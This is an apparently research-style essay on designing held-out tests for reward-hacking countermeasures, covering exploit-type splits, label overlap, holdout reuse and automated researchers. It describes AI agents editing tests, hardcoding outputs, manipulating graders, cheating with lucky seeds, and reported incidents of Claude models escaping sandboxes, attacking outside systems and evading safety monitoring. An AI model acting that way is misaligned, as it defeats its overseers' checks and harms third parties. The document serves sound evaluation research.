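Deshpande and colleagues chose a type of hack first, then had Claude Opus 4.5 write a realistic conversation containing it. Three software engineers independently labelled the conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 on whether a hack was present and 0.82 on its type. They accepted about 81% of the samples and rejected more of the subjective ones, such as complexity gaming.

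HackBench also consists largely of artificial hacks. Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and that the hacks that did occur covered only a few types. For 128 of the 169 transcripts, they had a language model insert hacking commands into an honest transcript and adjust the later output to match. Two other models audited the result, and people resolved disagreements between them. This method can supply examples of any type of hack, but they don't show that a model would ever use that type on its own.

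Planting the exploit, as in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids most of these problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does the same with text-based games. However, an agent may occasionally open a planted file while exploring.

Every method still needs a rule for borderline cases. Gabor and colleagues created a separate grey area for "heuristic solutions", which solve small inputs properly but guess on large ones, for instance by always printing 0. On well-specified problems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code hardcoded test cases 2.1% of the time and wrote heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time. Counting heuristic solutions as hardcoding would make the hardcoding rate more than ten times as high.

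### How do overlapping labels leak trained types into the test?

Terminal Wrench assigns 6,447 labels to 3,632 hacked attempts, about 1.8 each. In TRACE, about 39% of instances have more than one type. The most common pair is test modification (roughly, editing the tests) and test-case targeting (roughly, hardcoding).

In an invented example, a training set contains 500 attempts that edit the tests, and 150 of those also hardcode some outputs. The researchers want to hold out hardcoding, but they keep all 500 attempts because each one edits the tests. Penalizing these attempts therefore also penalizes hardcoding in 150 of them. If the model later hardcodes less, the researchers may conclude that the countermeasure generalized to hardcoding, when training had already penalized it.

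Overlap can also contaminate the test set. Suppose that on some test problems, hardcoding works only if the model also edits a test. A model that has learned only to leave the tests alone will fail to hack those problems, so its measured rate of hardcoding will drop.

Giving each attempt a single label hides the overlap between exploit types without removing it. Thaman records every category that a run triggers and also assigns a primary category using a fixed order, with tampering first and special-casing last. This is sensible for counting, but a run that both tampers with the tests and hardcodes outputs gets tampering as its primary category. A researcher who held out special-casing by primary category would therefore leave that run in training. Researchers should use all the labels and exclude from training any attempt that shows the held-out exploit, even if it also shows others.

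Some classes are also nested. BenchJack's class for trusting untrusted output generalizes its class for running the agent's code in the evaluator. Training on one and testing on the other would not fully separate the training and test exploits, even if every label were correct.

Tasks can also leak between training and testing. Several datasets in *RH-Detect* pair a hacked and an honest response to the same prompt, so a random split can put the same prompt in both training and testing. Quan and colleagues prevent this by keeping identical prompts on the same side of the split, and in a separate test they hold out whole datasets. Matching identical prompts won't catch close paraphrases, which are common in data generated from templates.

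### Which property should divide the two sets?

Even with perfect labels, researchers have to choose which difference between exploits to test. Each choice rules out some narrow explanations of a low hack rate and leaves others open.

The most direct split is by what the hack alters: the tests, the submitted outputs or the grader. A model that avoids the held-out type has learned more than to leave one target alone. But some of these targets are more alike than others. A model trained against editing the tests could learn to change only its solution file, which would also keep it from manipulating a grader stored in another file, but not from hardcoding outputs. Hardcoding is therefore the most informative exploit to hold out when the other two are in training.

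Exploits also differ in the access they need. Copying a leaked answer requires only reading, while editing the tests requires writing. In the two-player games built by Roth and colleagues, an agent could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of runs but inserted text in only 5.7%. Across twelve models, the averages were 17.5% for reading and 3.8% for inserting. A countermeasure trained on exploits that require writing should therefore be tested on exploits that require only reading, which models seem readier to use. Passing would show that the model has learned to do more than leave protected files unchanged. But it might still exploit anything left in plain view and avoid only places that look forbidden, such as a folder named after the grader.

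File permissions can block some exploits without the model's cooperation, but not reliably. After one round of patches to the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken, nearly all the original exploits failed. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks.

Splitting exploits by difficulty is risky if the harder ones are held out, because the model may fail to find them. Roth and colleagues hid the answer to a word-guessing game in a file, at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and surrounded by decoys. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five, even though the second level required only listing the current folder. EleutherAI likewise found that the exploit types a model learned last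 during fine-tuning were generally more complicated.

The reverse split, training on well-hidden exploits and testing on obvious ones, is more useful because a low hack rate is then much harder to explain by the model's not noticing the exploits. But the model may hack only when honest work is hard enough. In Thaman's chained tasks, exploit rates rose sharply at five steps, the first length that included a step whose result the agent could not check. Researchers should therefore vary the difficulty of the honest solution separately from the difficulty of the exploit.

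A developer with an imperfect monitor would most like to know whether training on the hacks the monitor catches also reduces the ones it misses. Splitting exploits by whether the monitor can detect them tests this directly, but what it can detect depends on what it reads. On Terminal Wrench, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it saw the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. Some of the missed hacks may differ from the caught ones only in how openly the agent described them. A model could then pass the held-out test by avoiding the same actions it was trained to avoid.

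This split also needs labels from something other than the monitor. The natural hacks in HackBench, for instance, are candidates that GPT-5.6 Sol picked out and people then confirmed, so they exclude any hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. Planted exploits don't have this problem.

Splitting by task domain shows whether good behaviour depends on the setting in which the model learned it. If the test uses one of HackBench's general hacks, such as fabricating results, the model may pass by recognizing a familiar exploit in a new setting. If it uses a task-specific hack, both the task and the exploit change, which makes the result harder to interpret. Comparisons of detectors across domains have the same problem. The four strongest detectors in *RH-Detect* were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-step tool use than on the others, but the tasks, transcript lengths and mix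 of hacks also differed, so Quan and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Splitting the tasks of a single benchmark is an even weaker test, because most of the flaws that BenchJack found affected either one task or every task, and a flaw in every task would appear on both sides of the split.

The last option is to train on exploits discovered before some date and test on later ones. This comes closest to deployment, when a model may encounter loopholes nobody knew about during training. But new discoveries can be variants of old ones, and a low hack rate may only mean that recent exploits are harder to find. Researchers also need to compare the discovery date with the cutoff date of the model's pretraining data, because that data may already describe the exploit.

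Repeated audits could provide such a sequence without years of waiting. BenchJack searches for exploits, a second agent patches the ones it finds, and BenchJack searches again. Researchers could train on exploits from the first search and hold out those from later ones. The later exploits work despite the patches for the earlier ones, though some may depend on the same underlying flaw.

For most studies, the best main split is by what the hack alters, because this is closest to the idea of an exploit type and researchers can build tasks where only one target is vulnerable. They should match the types on difficulty as closely as possible, and record what access each one needs and whether it is visible to the monitor. For example, these labels would let them see if a countermeasure works only on held-out types that require write access. They could then run a second test on newly discovered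 exploits to check whether their own list of types was too narrow.

### A complete design for the coding example

The coding task introduced at the beginning allows three exploits: editing the tests, hardcoding the expected outputs and manipulating the grader. The design has three rounds, each of which holds out one exploit and trains on the other two.

1. The researchers build four versions of every problem. Three versions each allow one exploit, and the fourth has no loophole. In the version that allows editing, the list stores the expected outputs in scrambled form, so the model can replace the list but can't copy answers from it. In the version that allows hardcoding, the files are read-only and scoring happens elsewhere, but only on the visible cases. In the version with a vulnerable grader, the scoring uses fresh inputs, which defeat stored answers.
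2. They divide the problems before creating any training data, for instance 400 for training and 200 for testing. All four versions of a problem stay on the same side.
3. They train two copies of one model on the two trained exploits and the loophole-free version. One copy receives the countermeasure. The untreated copy receives the same training and equally careful tuning.
4. They remove mixed cases. The held-out exploit can't succeed during training, but the model may still try it alongside another. The researchers drop every such attempt from both copies' training, and from any examples that they use to build the monitor.
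5. They check how similar the held-out exploit is to the trained ones, using a detector.
6. They test both copies on the held-out exploit, once with only the task and once with a prompt asking the model to look for exploits. They also run the loophole-free version to see whether the countermeasure has damaged honest work.

With three repetitions of each run, this takes 18 training runs. A study that used djinn's ready-made checkers could skip much of the first step.

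For the similarity check, the researchers train a detector to tell hacks of the two trained types from honest attempts, then test it on the held-out type. They can score it as Beigi and colleagues scored their Auditor, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the detector does nearly as well on the held-out type as on new examples of the trained types, the held-out type is probably very similar to them.

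The detector should be small and start with no knowledge of cheating. A large language model would recognize many held-out hacks even if it learned nothing from the hacks in the training set. In *RH-Detect*, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.962 with no special training. The hacked and honest attempts should also come from the same problems. Quan and colleagues warn that pooling datasets can make a detector look better than it is, because it may be separating easy hacks in one dataset from easy honest examples in another.

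A high score is a good reason to treat two types as one and hold them out together, but a low score is weaker evidence that they are separate. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, hacking spread between conversation and code even though detection hardly transferred, so a model can generalize between exploits even when a detector does not.

### Has the model held back, or failed to find the exploit?

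To separate restraint from failure to find the exploit, researchers can divide the model's hack rate when given only the task by its rate when asked to look for exploits:

$$\rho = \frac{H_{\text{unasked}}}{H_{\text{asked}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the model uses nearly every exploit it can find, even when nobody asks it to. A ratio near 0 means it can find exploits but usually doesn't use them. The UAR score makes a similar correction for image attacks.

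For the two models that EleutherAI fine-tuned and tested on djinn's held-out exploits, the ratios are:

$$\rho_{\text{GPT-OSS}} \approx \frac{0.25}{0.35} \approx 0.71 \qquad \rho_{\text{Qwen}} < \frac{0.05}{0.35} < 0.15$$

GPT-OSS exploited 25% of the problems without encouragement, but it failed to exploit about 65% even when asked, so most of the problems it didn't exploit are not evidence of restraint. Of the exploits it could find, it used roughly seven in ten without encouragement, while Qwen used fewer than one in seven.

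The correction matters even more when a countermeasure changes the model's ability. These results for the coding design are invented.

| Held-out exploit | Detector score | Untreated, unasked | Untreated, asked | Treated, unasked | Treated, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 0.91 | 40% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Hardcoding the outputs | 0.58 | 20% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| Manipulating the grader | 0.88 | 8% | 20% | 2% | 5% |

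The results for the three exploits give little reason to think that the countermeasure taught a general disposition, even though the average unasked hack rate falls from about 23% to 10%. For editing the tests, the ratio falls from 0.50 to about 0.13, so the model is holding back. But the detector score of 0.91 suggests that editing the tests closely resembles something in training, most likely manipulating the grader, so the model may have learned only to leave other files alone. For hardcoding, where that rule wouldn't help, the ratio barely moves, from 0.40 to 0.36. For manipulating the grader, the hack rate falls by three quarters but the ratio stays at 0.40, so the treated model has become worse at finding that exploit without becoming more restrained.

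Estimating the ratio precisely takes a fair amount of data. With 200 independent attempts in each condition, a ratio like GPT-OSS's would have a standard error of about 0.11. Researchers should calculate the ratio separately for each exploit type, because averages can hide differences between types. They should also avoid types that even the untreated model almost never finds when asked.

The asked rate also understates a model's ability to hack if the model doesn't follow the prompt. In Terminal Wrench, every prompt included an instruction to look for a way past the verifier, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts don't show whether Claude was reluctant to hack or just found the honest solution first. A countermeasure might make a model more reluctant to hack even when prompted to. That would lower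 the asked rate and raise the ratio, so real restraint would look like lost ability.

Researchers can check for this by telling the model exactly where the loophole is and that it may use it, though this measures whether the model can carry out the exploit more than whether it can find it. They can also briefly fine-tune a copy of the treated model to search for exploits, using only the trained types. If that copy then finds the held-out exploit as often as the untreated model does when asked, the countermeasure probably left the ability largely intact, and the treated model's low rate of finding the exploit when asked probably came from reluctance.

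## How does repeated tuning wear out a held-out suite?

Even a carefully split suite stops being held out once a team uses its results to decide which countermeasure to keep. Suppose a team trains twenty variants of a countermeasure, with different penalty sizes, monitor thresholds and prompts, and tests them all on the same held-out exploits. It keeps the variant with the lowest hack rate and reports that rate. No model has trained on those exploits, but the team has fitted its choice to them, much as researchers do when they choose a model by its results on DomainBed's hidden domain. The chosen variant's hack rate on exploits outside the suite will probably be higher than the reported rate.

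Part of the winner's lead is luck. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. Anyone who tests enough colours for a link will eventually find one that passes the usual significance test.

### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose all twenty variants have the same true hack rate of 10%, and the team tests each on 200 attempts. A variant will hack 20 times on average, but the count varies by chance, with a standard error of

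$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The lowest of twenty independent, roughly normal scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors below their mean. The lowest-scoring variant would therefore be expected to score about 6%, or 12 hacks in 200 attempts instead of 20. The team seems to have found a variant that hacks 40% less than the others, but all twenty are equally good, and this one would average 10% on 200 new attempts.

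The error grows slowly as a team tries more variants. The best of 100 would score about 4.7%. Running more attempts per variant shrinks the error, so with 2,000 attempts each, the best of twenty would score about 8.7%. If chance variation between attempts were the only problem, a team could solve it by running more attempts.

### Why do few exploit types make it worse?

Running more attempts can't make up for a small number of exploit types. One variant may happen to suppress the four types in the suite well and most other types badly, perhaps because its monitor watches file access and three of the four types involve files. Running that variant 100,000 times on the same four types would measure its hack rate on them very precisely, but wouldn't show that the rate is higher on most other types.

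Suppose every variant has the same average hack rate, 25%, across all exploit types. On any single type, a variant's rate varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points. For its average over a suite of $k$ types, the standard deviation is $8/\sqrt{k}$, or 4 points for four types. The best of twenty variants then scores $1.87 \times 4$, or about 7.5 points, below the 25% average, so its hack rate is about 17.5% on the suite and about 25% on new exploit types.

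The same calculation for other numbers gives these overstatements, in percentage points.

| Variants tried | 4 types | 13 types | 26 types | 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Reducing the overstatement for twenty variants to 1 point would take more than 220 types. djinn has 26.

The calculation assumes that the suite's types are a random sample of the types the model will meet later, that the deviations are roughly normal and independent across variants and types, and that there are enough attempts to ignore chance variation within each type. The 8-point figure is invented. Real variants of one countermeasure probably share many strengths and weaknesses, which makes the overstatement smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two variants' deviations, it falls from 7.5 points to about 5.3. Closely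 related exploit types make the overstatement larger, because four similar types provide less information than four independent ones. Chance variation also increases it. With only 50 attempts on each of the four types, the overstatement would be a little over 9 points.

The variants' true averages will usually differ too. If those averages have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the suite's noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

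$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the variants' true scores and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of twenty variants scores about 10.6 points below the average, and half of that difference is real. Keeping the variant with the lowest score is still sensible, since it is more likely to be good than one picked at random. But it is a mistake to report its score on the suite as an estimate of how it will do on new exploits.

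### When each variant depends on earlier results

So far, the team has fixed all its variants before the first test. Real teams look at the results and design the next variant accordingly, which can be much worse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data with nothing to find. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time. Half the examples were for training and half formed the holdout. A simulated analyst then did something quite ordinary:

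1. Find the attributes that correlate with the label in the training half.
2. Keep only those that also correlate with it, in the same direction, in the holdout.
3. Combine the 500 strongest into one classifier.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the holdout.

The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the same holdout to pick its 500 attributes. Each attribute matched the holdout labels only slightly, and only by chance, but the analyst had picked attributes whose chance matches all favored the correct label, so together they raised the score.

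*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on the public rankings of machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions and see their scores. The attacker submits random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, a rough calculation suggests the vote would score about 57% and the best single submission about 52%, although the true accuracy of both is 50%.

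An alignment team combines lucky guesses in a similar way, usually without meaning to attack its own suite, when it takes the monitor prompt from one successful variant, the penalty size from another and the data mix from a third.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both papers propose remedies that limit what each test reveals. The method that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout puts a program between the researcher and the holdout. For each classifier the researcher submits, the program does the following:

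1. It compares the classifier's score on the training data with its score on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, it returns the training score. The researcher learns only that the scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

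With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy in the random-data experiment. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real but weak relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the training and holdout results differ by more than the threshold on only a few of them.

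Reward hacking suites would break that condition if researchers took the first score from trained exploit types and the second from held-out ones. Hack rates on the two often differ a lot, so the gap would exceed the threshold on nearly every question and use up the budget. But the proof doesn't require the first score to come from training data. Researchers could instead compare scores on a development suite of untrained exploit types with scores on a sealed suite of other untrained types. The budget would then shrink only when those scores differ by more than the threshold.

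The Ladder is simpler. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the previous best:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_S(f_t), \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_S(f_t)$ is the error of submission $f_t$ on the test set and $R_t$ is the number the researcher sees. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best hack rate so far is 10%. The team sees 10% for variants that score 9%, 8.5% and 12%, so it can't exploit the small differences between them. It sees 6% for a variant that scores 6%.

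With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, whereas an attacker can push the error of an ordinary ranking up to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt recomputed a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original system even though it hides small improvements.

The Ladder would miss more real improvements on a suite with four exploit types. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If we keep the assumptions of the example above and treat each exploit type as one example, that margin is about 5.7 points, so a real improvement of 3 points would usually go unreported. No mechanism avoids this trade-off entirely. Blum and Hardt proved that some error of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ is unavoidable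 in the worst case, even when researchers fix all their submissions in advance.

If many users each have an account with its own Ladder, the test data needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A lab with ten teams or automated agents working on the same countermeasure would do better to give them one shared account.

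### ImageNet and Kaggle held up better than feared

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for about a decade, so there was good theoretical reason to distrust the scores. To check them, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and labelling instructions.

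Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Tuning doesn't seem to have caused the drop, although theory predicts this kind of damage. If it had, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. But the ranking barely changed, and the better models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

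Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled photos, differing in how many online workers had agreed that a photo matched its label. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points relative to the original set. This seemingly minor choice about which photos to include seems to have affected accuracy more than years of tuning did. The experiment doesn't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

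Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test because it splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. In one competition with over 35,000 submissions, the public scores were accurate even among the top tenth. When the best submissions in other large competitions showed a gap between the two scores, it was usually less than a point.

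These results surprised many people in the field, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also describes them as surprising. Later evidence is a little less reassuring, since *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some overtuning in about 40% of the automated searches it examined.

Nobody is sure why reuse did so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may unintentionally imitate the Ladder by building only on clear improvements. The models may also have been too similar for luck to add much to the best score. The CIFAR-10 networks made many of the same errors, and correlated errors reduce the overstatement, as in the calculation above.

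### Does this reassurance extend to a handful of exploit types?

The Kaggle result probably extends to new problems with the same exploits, because a competition's private examples come from the same population as its public ones. The equivalent for reward hacking would be to tune on some coding problems where the model can hardcode outputs, then test on others. With a few thousand problems in each set, a team can try twenty variants with little risk of overfitting.

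For claims about new exploit types, however, the sample size that matters is the number of types. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand examples, which leaves little cause for concern if researchers design their models before looking at the results. Roelofs and colleagues suggest the same number as a reasonable minimum. A suite with four exploit types and 2,500 attempts on each reaches ten thousand attempts but samples only four types.

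One of Kaggle's few exceptions had the same structure. Its test set contained about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the public and private scores of the best submissions differed substantially. Another exception had only 90 public test examples. Roelofs and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to tuning, partly because small test sets give noisy scores anyway, but anyone who relied on the public scores would have been misled whatever the cause. A suite with a handful of exploit types is much more like these exceptions than like ImageNet.

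The ImageNet models also differed widely in accuracy, from 35% to 83% among the examples that Recht and colleagues report in detail. The new test set measured each model's accuracy to within about a point, so almost all of a good model's lead was real. Twenty variants of one penalty, however, may differ by only a few points on a suite whose scores are uncertain by at least that much, so their ranking could easily change on new exploits.

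### The tests that Anthropic added after its incidents

Pre-release tests for AI models have the same weakness, because developers must choose in advance which situations to cover. In late summer 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

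Anthropic says it saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The company has since added three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests.

| Added scenario | What the test counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
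|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercise with no permitted solution | Severely harmful actions | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Task that requires leaving a sandbox | Attempts to leave | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack | Attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did much better on the first two scenarios. But when they took harmful actions in the security exercise, their reasoning correctly described the environment as simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the rates imply for real systems.

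Every released model scored zero on the third scenario, a result that would be hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic also ran the scenario on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to hack rewards, and that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This at least confirms that the scenario can detect a model inclined to attack. A model like this is worth keeping for any suite, so developers can check later that the test still works.

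The first results from a new test are the most informative. Anthropic built a separate evaluation of biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the two newer models scored below 2. The company had not been tracking this behaviour closely before the incidents, so it can't have tuned the newer models to the evaluation. The same improvement would be weaker evidence once developers adjust models in response to their scores during training.

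A tuned test can still catch failures. A high failure rate is a bad sign, and perhaps a worse one than before tuning, because it stayed high despite the developers' efforts to lower it. The test can also show that a fixed problem has returned after a change to the training. But a low rate is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations the developers did not anticipate, as with the blackmail test in *Teaching Claude Why*.

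Tests can also be too noisy for the decisions that depend on them. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early training environments that rewarded respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model, and Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake. No one had tuned anything to the alignment tests, but they were not sensitive enough to make the loss in safety obvious.

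### How fast can automated researchers use up a suite?

A human team may need months to try a hundred variants, while automated agents need days. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on the standard alignment problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

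Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions any number of times and see the score each time.

The agents used this feedback partly to cheat. For example, they tried many random seeds and kept the lucky ones, which is the best-of-twenty calculation in practice. Limiting submissions suppressed such hacks only when the agents got around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they used their submissions more carefully but still used the same hacks.

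To find out how much of the progress was real, the researchers tested the agents' two best methods, developed for judging chat responses, on mathematics and code. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers had retuned the settings for each new dataset, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods transfer. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only half a point, within the noise.

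Much of the gain was therefore real, but it depended on features of the original data and models. The second method, for example, relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse on code. A fresh sample of chat questions would not have exposed this weakness.

A follow-up from August 2026 took more precautions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods against ten failures, including reward hacking. For each failure they separated the tests by use:

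- The agents improved their methods on three to five benchmarks. They saw the scores but never the test examples.
- The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods.
- A set of open-ended audits, which played no part in any choice, served as the final test.

The agents' score was a geometric mean over the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one got no credit. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the chosen methods also did better in almost all final audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This fits the arithmetic, since a suite with few types leaves the most room for lucky or narrow solutions.

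Chen and colleagues also point out that each winning score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150. With 150 equally good methods and independent errors, the winning score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the average. The pace is similar for much larger models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours when Anthropic had it repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, an unused suite could become heavily tuned in about three days.

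### Rules for keeping a suite sealed

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. For reward hacking, this means setting aside whole exploit types that the people and agents developing the countermeasure never see. Someone outside the team should keep these exploit types and run the tests. With 26 types, a team might train on ten, tune on a development suite of eight and hold back the other eight.

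With the figures used earlier, choosing the best of twenty variants on eight development types would overstate its success by about 5 points. Testing only that winner on the sealed types removes this bias, but the sealed score would still have a standard error of nearly 3 points from the choice of types alone. A result of 18% would therefore be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 24%. Narrowing that range would require more exploit types, because more attempts would not reduce this error.

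The number of looks at the sealed suite should be small and fixed in advance, for example one for each model the developer plans to release. All teams and agents working on the countermeasure should share this allowance. Each answer should also reveal as little as possible. Even if the keeper says only whether the hack rate is below an agreed limit, twenty answers can form about a million different sequences, each of which could lead the team to a different countermeasure. If the keeper stops after the second "no", only 211 sequences are possible. Dwork and colleagues show that the risk of a misleading result grows at most in proportion to the number of possible sequences. Separate rates for each exploit type would reveal much more, so the keeper should withhold them until the suite is retired.

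Newly discovered exploits are the best replacement for types that have become familiar. A developer who finds one should test existing models and countermeasures on it before patching it or adding it to any training data, because there is only one chance to test on it while it is new. The developer can then add the exploit to the development suite, and later to the training set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly recommends keeping several test sets for benchmarks and using each old one for tuning after its round is over.

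Rerunning the older variants on the new exploits also shows whether the old suite has worn out. If the later variants hack less than the earlier ones on the old suite but not on the new exploits, tuning is the likely reason. A higher hack rate on the new exploits isn't enough evidence by itself, because those exploits may just be more tempting, as the new ImageNet images were probably harder.

Every report should state how many variants the team tried, including abandoned ones, runs by automated agents, and repeated seeds if the team kept the best. It should also give the number of exploit types and the spread of scores between variants, so that readers can estimate how much of the best variant's lead is luck. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, and the system then locked the description. A log of such descriptions would also give an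 accurate count of variants with almost no extra work.

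## What can a held-out exploit test not show?

Suppose a team splits its exploits sensibly, keeps the suite sealed and tests only once. The team finds that its countermeasure cuts hacking on the held-out types as much as on the trained ones. This is good evidence that the countermeasure is more than a narrow patch. But it doesn't explain why the model avoided the held-out exploits, and the team may have missed some hacks.

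### The model may have read about the exploit

An exploit type left out of a countermeasure's training can still have appeared in the model's pretraining data, in papers and forum posts about reward hacking. Such text could teach the model how an exploit works, and could also change how readily the model cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the second effect at Anthropic in January 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*.

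The researchers generated two large sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often hacks rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. The researchers continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks that invited mild cheating, such as writing a persuasive phone review that could leave out the phone's faults. The table shows hack rates for the two most capable models.

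| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Documents about hacking roughly doubled the models' rate of hacking, and documents about honesty reduced it somewhat. Two of the smaller models didn't follow this pattern, each with one of the document sets.

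The effect on serious hacks was very small. After light further training, Haiku models trained on documents about Claude hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of Python tasks, compared with 0.02% for models trained on neither set of documents. More realistic post-training removed this increase, although some of the milder hacking remained. Hu and colleagues also trained on around 100 million tokens about this one subject, which they consider a key limitation.

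But the post-training may have hidden part of the effect. In another experiment, the models reasoned very little about reward after training on helpful answers. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. Every model hacked more, but those previously trained on text about Claude hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

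A held-out test on well-documented exploits can't show whether the countermeasure works as well on exploits nobody has written about. The test compares two copies of one model with the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain a difference between them. But the countermeasure might work by strengthening a concept of cheating that the model learned in pretraining, in which case it would work better on well-documented exploits. A team could check this by inventing a few exploits, keeping them unpublished, and comparing how much the countermeasure reduces cheating on those and on familiar types.

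### Good behaviour may depend on context

In August 2026 Anthropic described Hacker-Opus, a large model that it had deliberately trained on 80 production environments it knew were hackable. The model learned to hack them. In simulations, it also did much worse things: it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack.

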